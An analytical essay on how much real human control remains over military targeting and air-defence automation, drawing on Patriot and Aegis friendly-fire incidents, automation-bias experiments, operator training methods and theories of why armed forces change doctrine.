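An auditor could use the records below to estimate how much control people have in practice in most units that use targeting software. Many of the records will be classified, so the list is mainly for inspectors, parliamentary staff and allied officers who have access. People without access can ask whether each record exists.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
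| Times at which each proposal appeared, a reviewer opened it and someone approved it | Median and shortest review, by type of target and hour of the day |
| Refusals and files sent back, by reviewer and shift | Rates near zero, or a fall after a reviewer got into trouble for refusing |
| Rosters and queue lengths | Minutes available per target on the busiest nights |
| Tests with planted false targets, and blind re-reviews of past approvals | Estimates of d and e |
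| Every version of the SOP, with signatures | Checks that became optional, and who made them so |
| Orders delegating strike authority | Changes of rank, and how many approvals each holder makes |
| Software settings and model versions | What happens to unreviewed targets, and updates since the last training |
| Warnings shown and overridden | Who overrode them and what reason they gave |
| Date and origin of the evidence for each target | Old imagery, or a "second source" that the same software had marked |
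| Doubts that analysts reported | Whether the target came off the list |
| No-strike list updates and damage assessments | Long gaps, and reviews that nobody ordered |

Refusal rates are among the easiest of these to collect, and they set an upper limit on d. If 10 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse only 1 percent of all proposals, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if every refusal is correct. To catch 80 percent of the errors, they would have to refuse at least 8 percent of all proposals.

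Planted targets measure d more directly. If a unit catches 40 of 50 in an exercise, its d is 80 percent, give or take 11 points. The unit will probably do worse on a real night shift, when nobody expects a test.

Two rows of the table come from the Minab strike. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. Cohen reports that the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week of the strike, but that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told him that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

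### Unit procedures proposed in The Cove

Units need not wait for an auditor, or for new doctrine. The article in The Cove imagines an Australian commander at 2:47 a.m. with 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has recommended, and no SOP for the situation. It proposes five procedures that a unit could try at its next exercise:

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike.
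2. Staff flag a target if the data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has recently changed. The flag does not stop the strike, but it requires fuller records and can prompt a review afterwards.
3. A second officer must agree to strikes above a set level of risk. The SOP fixes that officer's rank and the longest delay allowed.
4. The legal officer asks five set questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
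5. Every strike that began with an AI recommendation leaves a record of the model, its score and the checks made, which the higher headquarters collects.

The first is quick and creates a useful record, but a commander who hears "point nine four" read aloud learns nothing new about the target. The flag resembles the warnings that commanders bypassed before Minab and would probably fail the same way under the same pressure. The second officer and the first legal question are more promising because they could bring in someone or something the software has not influenced. Both need time, and in the article's scenario the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, which leaves six seconds for each of the five questions.

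## How operators are trained to check a machine

A second officer or a lawyer can stop a bad strike only if they know how the software goes wrong. Little is public about how armed forces teach this for target-ranking software. The closest comparison is with two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which have had automatic modes since the 1980s. Both follow aircraft and missiles on radar, label them as friendly or hostile, and guide interceptors towards them. Both can fire without anyone's approval, and crews of both have shot down aircraft they should have left alone.

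### How Patriot came to run on automatic

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out and ranks threats, and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The history of the automatic mode comes mainly from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is far more likely.

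When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. The Army was very pleased with the results, and then reduced operator training and the experience level of crews. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study that compares Patriot with Aegis.

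### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the pilot began to descend, the flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

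The battery then sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have tried the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but its crew had never received them. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

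The screen now showed a missile coming at the crew, and they had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

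The ministry calls the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and both may be true. The system's operating mode is less clear. The ministry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from its headquarters. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong label. The British account of a crew deciding and then launching fits that description, so there was probably a human in the loop when the battery shot down the Tornado.

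### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned them to "ready". Eleven days later, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

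US Central Command's summary gave a different account, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures.

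Hawley's version suggests that the director needed to know what "ready" does in automatic mode, while Central Command's suggests that he needed to ask whether the second report was independent of the first. A good training course would teach both lessons, but Hawley's version is probably the better guide to the launch, because he studied the case for the Army and explains how it happened. Central Command's summary does not say why anyone mistook a jet for a missile.

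### What investigators blamed, and what the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. The board blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls: poor friend-or-foe identification, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic operating mode suited to heavy missile attacks. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile engaged.

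This ratio makes trusting the system risky even when it is very accurate. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 occasions, so those two mistakes were 18 percent of their engagements. An operator who had watched the system handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it classified a target as a missile.

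Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory put more weight on how the Army had prepared its crews. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that the crews did what they had been taught. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

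The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to an engagement. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 and to teach trainees how to question the system's labels. Hawley's team also tried out a course built on deliberate practice, in which expert instructors set progressively harder cases, with positive results. Units then bought the extra training equipment, but hardly any adopted the teaching method.

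In 2017, Hawley still thought courses were too short. He also found that the Army moved people on before they became proficient, although research suggests that basic competence takes several years of full-time work. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The Army seems to have fixed the settings and some of the lessons fairly quickly, but to have hardly changed how it managed operators' careers.

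### Graded control on Aegis

Aegis crews can hand over work to the computer in stages through "doctrine statements". These are preset rules in the ship's combat system and have little to do with doctrine in the usual sense of published guidance. A rule might make the computer label any track hostile if it is inside a given area, moving faster than a given speed, heading for the ship and not answering IFF. Kahn and colleagues describe the main settings.

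| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track and sensor data | Decides whether the track is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| IFF, identification and drop-track rules | Queries tracks in a set area, labels them, removes likely clutter | Chooses which rules to switch on, checks labels, decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fires manually |
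| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the set conditions | Sets the conditions beforehand and can halt an engagement |

Several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, work together to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also certifies the whole ship. A senior Navy official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) said fleet commanders do not certify units to deploy unless they are manned, trained and equipped. The official also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, which makes it harder to know what certification guarantees.

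Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence that the service teaches scepticism. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. But it adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew trained to follow that rule would probably have fired at the Tornado too, even if it doubted its IFF equipment.

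### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew would not have shot down the airliner if they had trusted the system's data more.

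*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, questions how much of this to blame on the crew, arguing that procurement officials and contractors set operators up to fail through decisions made years earlier. It counts the *Vincennes* among its cases. The Navy's investigation partly supported that view. It found that stress had distorted how the crew read their data, but it also recommended studying ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy then paid for a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which studied displays and team training together. The sceptical manual also dates from after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy trained crews in 1988.

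The Navy had still not solved the problem by December 2024, when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, in the Red Sea, mistook two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at them. The first jet's crew ejected safely before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The causes closely resemble those of 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was out. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* adds that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". After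 the first report of a possible mistake, almost five minutes passed without the strike group's battle watch captain ordering a ceasefire.

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but they also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives.

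### Whether training explains the difference

Because the two services used similar technology in different ways, Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations shape how far people defer to a machine. This explains fairly well *how* the crews went wrong. The Patriot crews accepted a false label, as their training encouraged, while the *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct data.

It does much less to explain how often they went wrong. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked for every mistake, which no public source seems to give. The technology also differed more than the comparison suggests. Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, whereas an Aegis crew can switch on one rule and leave the others off. The mission mattered too, because a Patriot crew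 that hesitates over a real ballistic missile may not get another chance to shoot it down.

Design faults can defeat even a well-trained crew. *Machine Failing* recounts the Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in 1991. The Patriot computer lost precision after running for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix but had not hurried to install it because they did not expect anyone to run the system that long without a restart. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws the strongest conclusion from such problems. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so the group wants certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Early certification is sensible, but "largely fixed" is an overstatement, because the Army added Weapon Safe to a system that was already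 about 20 years old.

On this evidence, training and doctrine best explain what crews did in the last minute, while design, equipment and mission mattered more for how often crews faced that situation. The *Gettysburg* also suggests that a service's habits may not be permanent, because a navy with decades of practice in favouring human decisions still sent out a crew that assumed its equipment was working.

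### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that automation bias can kill, but experiments are better at showing how common it is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. A short introductory briefing could therefore do harm if it gives analysts confidence without teaching them where the software fails. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the result is only a starting point for judging trained officers.

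Public experiments on serving officers or targeting analysts seem rare, even in 2025 and 2026, so the best numbers on trained professionals come from medicine. In a German experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with what they thought was an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

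| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These figures roughly indicate the share of errors that reviewers catch, *d* in the formula for wrong targets. The 40 percent assumed there for hurried reviewers falls within the range for radiologists, who were not working in combat. The comparison is rough because a mammogram rating has several categories, while choosing a target is closer to yes or no. Still, 80 percent would be an optimistic assumption for a tired night shift that has not been tested.

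In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, explanations from the software did little to help people resist its errors. The study asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. Deliberately biased AI advice cut their accuracy from 73 percent by about 11 percentage points, or by 9 points when the AI also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on. In war, highlighting the part of a truck that led software to label it an ammunition carrier may mostly make a wrong label more persuasive.

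Experience does not reliably protect people either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* compares the radiologists with pilots in a 1998 study, where experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems the automation had failed to flag. Years of seeing a system work may teach someone to stop checking it. The kind of experience probably matters more than the amount, and analysts most need experience of the system being wrong.

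### What a course can include

**Seeded errors** are false targets that instructors mix with real ones. If 2 percent of the software's proposals are wrong, an analyst who practises on 200 realistic cases will meet only about four errors, which is too few to learn from. A course might start with 40 errors in 200 cases and then reduce the share until it is close to what she will see at work. Instructors also have to count mistaken refusals, because an analyst who refuses all 200 proposals catches every error but also refuses every real target.

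**Practice without the tool** maintains the skill operators need to check it. Hawley notes that operators lose basic proficiency when the machine does the work, and respond slowly when they have to take over. The brigade's analyst could spend one shift a month finding vehicles in raw video.

**Calibration scores** compare how sure people are with how often they are right. A common one, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst says she is 90 percent sure that each of ten trucks is military, and seven are. Her score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as if she had said "50 percent" every time. If she had said 70 percent, she would have scored 0.21. Instructors could score the software's confidence figures in the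 same way, so that analysts learn how often it is right when it gives a figure such as 87 out of 100.

**Refusal drills** give people practice in stopping an attack that everyone else expects to go ahead. The Navy already has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders in the *Truman* group that night saw the danger too late to use it. In a drill, a junior sailor could raise a doubt while instructors time how long the captain takes to hold fire, repeating the exercise until the delay is short. The doubt should sometimes be wrong, and the instructor should still thank the sailor.

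Drills should also teach people to ask why several reports agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes authorising fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement. The platoon engaged the wrong location and two American soldiers were wounded. No AI was involved, but as with the Patriot batteries in Central Command's account, several reports seemed to confirm each other and all of them were wrong.

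There is still little evidence that these methods work in military units. Hawley's trial supports deliberate practice in general, and *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) reports the development and validation of an Army training tool for firing decisions. Neither tests whether crews make fewer mistakes in war, and such mistakes are so rare that a direct test is hardly possible. A unit can at least compare how many seeded errors its people catch before a course and six months after it.

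### What the US services require

The certification requirement in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers Patriot crews and the crews of many attack drones, but not analysts who use Maven to rank targets. Their commanders or services can still require a qualification, but there appears to be no published minimum of hours for Maven users or standard for how many wrong proposals they must catch.

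Slightly more is public about drone training. In August 2025, the Army held its first Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, which lasted three weeks and was for soldiers who fly small attack drones. The services are also setting up new career fields for robotics, which might keep operators in one job longer than Patriot crews stayed. But the length of a course is a poor measure of how well it teaches soldiers to check a machine, because a soldier could spend all three weeks learning to fly, navigate and arm a drone without ever seeing its software lock onto the wrong vehicle.

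Certificates can also overstate how well operators are prepared. Hawley found that before 2003 Patriot training focused on certifying crews for the duty roster, and that success in rote drills became the measure of readiness. In 2011, he quoted the Pentagon's test director as saying that Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard required. Someone assessing a Maven or drone unit should therefore ask to see the certification test and check how many false targets it includes, what the pass mark is, whether people can fail, and how long ago the software last changed.

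### Machine speed and limits set beforehand

Some specialists doubt that any training can make a person a reliable check on a fast machine. Hawley comes fairly close to this view. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", because people cannot stay alert for long periods when nothing happens. An Army general described the Patriot operator's shift to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who insist on approving each shot, and that a high level of automation is clearly necessary.

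The usual reply is that people can use their judgment earlier, when they have time. They can decide which area the system may defend, what speed and height count as a threat, and when automatic fire has to stop. Aegis doctrine statements work this way, as do the safe corridors for returning aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting specialist writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, makes the related argument that targeting doctrine must specify the points at which human intervention is required.

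The reply is correct but incomplete, because preset limits failed in two ways in the 2003 shootdowns. The criteria that mislabelled the Tornado were one such limit, and people had set them too broadly. Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible limit, but an ambiguous order removed it. Limits can also be too strict. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, and that they were lucky Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

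Officers therefore have to learn and practise setting limits. Before switching on an automatic rule, a crew could run it against a recording of the previous week's air traffic and count how many friendly aircraft it would have fired at. With a lopsided ratio like the one over Iraq, even one or two would be a strong reason to tighten the rule. The crew could repeat the test with the IFF switched off, since IFF failed in both the Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases. They would also need to rehearse what each order does in each mode, which the tactical director in 2003 had either not learned or could not remember.

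Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, but not in close ground combat. The distinction is useful, although the sky over Iraq in 2003 was cluttered. By his test, the truck beside the farm would be hard for a machine to judge. A person can judge it more easily than an incoming missile, because a parked truck usually allows minutes rather than seconds. For targets like the truck, the objection about machine speed applies only if the headquarters chooses to work at machine speed, and most of the training methods above could still help.

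## Why armed forces change their doctrine: the main explanations

The US Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode and later made it the default. Scholars of military innovation disagree about who or what starts a change like this. If civilian leaders do, a forecaster should watch for new directives as the best warning. If units in combat do, a brigade's standard operating procedures will change long before any directive does.

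### Pressure from civilians

Armies are often accused of resisting change, a charge that O'Brien (2016) calls fairly predictable for the US Army in *The Doctrine of Military Change*. In 1984 Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, argued that large organisations work by routine, and that officers who rose by mastering the routines have little reason to replace them. They also rarely get to test a new method in a real war. Posen therefore expects the push to come from civilians, who intervene when a foreign threat frightens them. According to Small Wars Journal's (2025) summary of the model, civilians lack the knowledge to write doctrine, so they rely on "mavericks", officers who already think change is necessary.

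In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tested two theories on France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Organisation theory explains why armed forces keep their existing doctrine, while balance-of-power theory holds that states respond to the strength of their rivals. He found balance-of-power theory more useful. His best case is Britain, where ministers who were worried about German bombers moved money towards fighters in the late 1930s, although the air staff preferred bombers.

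France fits Posen's explanation less well. Elizabeth Kier, another political scientist, points out that French war plans became defensive in 1929, before Hitler took power. French planners also used their country's weakness compared with Germany to argue for attack in the 1920s and for defence in the 1930s. And when Charles de Gaulle, a maverick officer, asked the parliamentarian Paul Reynaud to support an armoured force, the high command dropped him from its promotion list. A defender of Posen can reply that Reynaud held no government office at the time and so lacked the power to help him, but this doesn't explain why the planners drew opposite conclusions from the same weakness. Threat seems to explain when leaders pay attention to doctrine better than it explains what doctrine they then write.

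In *Political Institutions and Military Change*, Deborah Avant assumes that people at every level want more political power, so officers respond to civilian goals when they expect a reward for it. In Britain, the cabinet normally controls parliament, so officers can tell what will be rewarded. In the United States, the president and Congress may want different things, which leaves the army more room to follow its own ideas. Avant uses this difference to explain why the British Army adapted fairly easily to the Boer War and the Malayan Emergency, while the US Army was reluctant to change in Vietnam.

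Avant is explaining whether an army changed its methods, not whether it won, so her argument can hold even if Malaya was an easier war. The insurgents there came mostly from one ethnic minority and got little help from abroad, but an army can fail to adapt to an easy war too. *Armed forces, states and threats* (2009), an MIT dissertation, presents a greater difficulty for her argument. It finds that British forces keep authority over their own area of competence, while French civilians can micromanage doctrine. If Avant is right, the more responsive army is not the more closely supervised one. This is possible, since a government whose officers already share its aims has less need to supervise them, but it means that counting civilian controls is a poor way to test her argument.

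In 2026, the US president and a Senate committee disagree about military AI, which comes close to the divided government she describes. Officers can cite the White House to argue against a human check, or the committee to argue for keeping it.

### Careers and habits inside a service

Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), argues that senior officers play the main role in changing doctrine. In peacetime, ideas are not tested in battle, so the people who decide promotions largely determine which ideas survive. In Rosen's account, change begins when respected senior officers conclude that the conditions of war have changed. They develop a "theory of victory", an account of how their service will win the next war, and turn it into new tasks for units to master. Then they create a promotion path so that young officers who practise those tasks can rise without going back to the old specialities.

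The last step makes change slow. An American officer usually takes about 25 years to become a general or admiral, so a lieutenant who joined one of the new robotics career fields in 2026 would get there in about 2051. A service can shorten the wait by retraining officers in mid-career, as the US Navy did with its early aviators, but only if senior officers are willing to do so.

Rosen may have cause and effect the wrong way round, because a service that has already decided to fight differently will promote people who are good at the new method. The dates can settle this in a particular case. Rosen's account looks much stronger if the promotion path opened while the service was still arguing about the new method.

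Rosen also limits this account to peacetime, and treats wartime and technological innovation as separate problems with their own timelines. The line between peace and war is hard to draw for the United States. Diplomatic Courier's review of the book *Adaptation Under Fire* calls the division artificial, because much of the Pentagon's senior leadership was preoccupied with the next war while troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Rosen's slow mechanism could therefore apply to a headquarters while a faster one applies to its units.

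Kier explains doctrine by organisational culture, the beliefs and values that officers share and take for granted. In her account, civilians limit an army for domestic reasons, and officers then choose a doctrine that their culture makes seem possible within those limits. In 1928 the French left and its republican allies, who feared that a professional army might turn against the Republic, cut conscription to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could not carry out an offensive, so they planned to defend. Officers in another army might have responded to the same law by simplifying their attack drills.

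Porch (2000), in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that France and Britain lost because they executed their doctrines badly, not because the doctrines were wrong. He may be right, but his objection mostly concerns Kier's account of the defeat, not her account of where the doctrine came from. Circularity is a more serious problem, because culture cannot explain a defensive doctrine if that doctrine is the only evidence of a defensive culture. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, adds that most scholars who write about culture treat it as secondary to threats and technology, and that even Kier first gives it "causal autonomy" and then qualifies the claim.

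Researchers can answer this objection by establishing the culture from evidence older than the change, such as academy courses, training manuals and the opinions that got officers shunned. Griffin's favourite example is Dima Adamsky's comparison of how three countries dealt with information technology in war. The United States built the most advanced systems, the Soviet Union was first to recognise that they changed the character of war, and Israel was first to apply them directly, though for narrow battlefield purposes. Adamsky attributes these differences to strategic culture. The Soviet case may have a simpler explanation, since Soviet officers expected the systems to be used against them and so had the most reason to notice their significance.

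### What a force can afford to change

Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of an innovation between countries depends on whether they have enough money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how they recruit, train and operate. Rich countries will adopt an expensive innovation that fits their existing units, but if a cheap innovation requires a new kind of organisation, newcomers may adopt it while rich and experienced forces do not.

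His example of the second kind is suicide bombing. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz argues that it requires a high degree of organisational change, which explains why al-Qaeda adopted it but older groups that had been successful, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not.

But the IRA had other reasons to hold back, including that its supporters might well have found the tactic repellent. To guard against inferring capacity from adoption after the fact, Horowitz uses measures that an observer can take in advance: the age of the organisation, its spending on experiments, and how narrowly it defines its main task. These measures are rough, but they make it possible to show that the theory is wrong.

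AI creates a further difficulty because its cost depends on how it is used. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it with electricity or the combustion engine rather than with a particular weapon, so his theory has to be applied to one use at a time. Target-ranking software runs on equipment that a headquarters already has and does not replace the commander. An autonomous aircraft that replaces a squadron's pilots costs more and also threatens the careers of the people who would have to approve it.

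### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom surveyed the research and found that nearly all of it described change from the top down. He pointed to cases in which field units had changed how they fought before anyone senior told them to. German crews in the Spanish Civil War used an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun against tanks because it was what they had. A German Army review in 1937 dismissed the gun for that purpose, but crews kept using it against tanks, and it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

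When soldiers meet a problem that their doctrine does not solve, the danger gives them a strong reason to improvise, and other units copy whatever seems to work. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave researchers many more cases to study and, as Griffin notes, unusual access to Western forces.

Some of that later work casts doubt on whether such changes last. Sergio Catignani, writing about the British Army in Afghanistan, argued that good improvisation by troops can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Nina Kollars studied the armed trucks that American soldiers built in Vietnam and again in Iraq. The soldiers' informal networks dealt with the immediate problem well but didn't produce permanent change. Raphael Marcus describes a partial exception in Israel, whose army set up formal systems for collecting tactical lessons during its conflict with Hezbollah. The US Army's lessons-learned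 centre at Fort Leavenworth does similar work, so American improvisations are now more likely to be written into a manual.

Whether a shortcut lasts may not matter much for human control. If the brigade's night shift stops checking high-scoring trucks and resumes six months later, nobody will have checked those trucks in the meantime, even though doctrine never changed.

### Predictions about autonomy

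Griffin complains that scholars in this field are oddly reluctant to disagree, and that they present their explanations as complementary when they should compete. Applying each explanation to autonomy makes the disagreements clearer. Most of the original works predate target-ranking software, so the predictions about autonomy extend their arguments.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
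|---|---|---|
| Posen: threat and civilian intervention | Doctrine allows more machine-initiated action soon after a threat grows, on a civilian leader's order and with help from dissenting officers | Services make the change without civilian pressure, or years of pressure achieve nothing |
| Avant: civilian institutions | While the president and Congress disagree, US services follow orders on autonomy unevenly; British services follow their government sooner | All the US services make the same change promptly despite the dispute |
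| Rosen: promotion paths | No service makes autonomous systems central to how it fights until officers who made their careers in them reach flag rank | A service does so by 2035 under pilots, tank officers and submariners, with no new route to promotion |
| Kier: organisational culture | Under the same directive, each service sets human checks that resemble its older habits | Services soon settle on the same checks for similar weapons |
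| Horowitz: cost and organisational change | Target-ranking software spreads quickly, even to poorer forces; aircraft that replace pilots spread slowly, even in rich ones | Air forces replace squadrons with autonomous aircraft before most headquarters use the software |
| Grissom: change from below | Units in combat weaken or move the human check before doctrine allows it | SOPs and approval logs change only after new doctrine appears |

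The quick spread of the Maven Smart System already fits the first half of Horowitz's prediction. But anyone making that prediction now knows that Maven spread quickly, so this is weak support, and the second half is a better test.

Rosen and Grissom differ most on speed. Rosen's account implies that change takes decades, while Grissom's implies months. Both could be right, but about different kinds of change. A night shift can stop checking trucks this week, while the Air Force may take a generation to accept that most of its aircraft have no pilot. The change on the night shift matters sooner to someone worried about the truck beside the farm.

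### Adoption and the decision to fire

Most of these works explain whether a force adopts a technology or a way of fighting. They explain much less about who decides to fire. With Patriot, adoption and the change in firing control came years apart. The Army fielded the system in 1984, and a history of its adoption might stop there. The firing decision passed to the machine only in 1991, and the Army gave part of it back to operators after the shootdowns of 2003.

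A related problem is that, as Grissom observed, researchers in practice count a change as innovation only if it makes a force fight better. A change that speeds up firing but weakens the crew's ability to spot a friendly aircraft may drop out of the literature, or appear there as a success. Histories written to explain adoption therefore need rereading with attention to the person who gave the order or pressed the button, even where they mention that person only in passing.

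### What to record in each case

Five facts make it possible to compare the explanations across cases. Patriot's automatic mode shows what an entry looks like.

| Fact to record | Patriot's automatic mode |
|---|---|
| First combat use | 1991, against Iraqi Scuds |
| First formal doctrine | Guidance advised against the mode in 1984 and made it the default by 2002 |
| Who controlled promotion | The Army, which moved operators on before they became proficient; whether enthusiasts for automation rose faster is unclear |
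| Who made the firing decision before and after | Before, an operator authorised each shot; afterwards, the system fired unless an operator stopped it |
| What forced the change | Missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step |

The order of events helps most in choosing between these explanations. Combat use came before the doctrine that endorsed it, as Grissom would expect. A civilian order before both would have favoured Posen's explanation, and a new promotion path before both would have favoured Rosen's. Testing Avant's argument requires knowing which civilians wanted the change and what they could offer officers in return. Comparing another service with similar equipment helps test Kier's argument, and the Navy's more graded use of automation on Aegis gives it some support. Horowitz's theory also fits, but the fit is not very informative because switching modes required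 almost nothing of a crew.

It required so little because engineers had built the automatic mode years before anyone used it in combat. Designers play little part in any of the six explanations, so the entry on what forced a change should also state whether the machine already had the option and who put it there.

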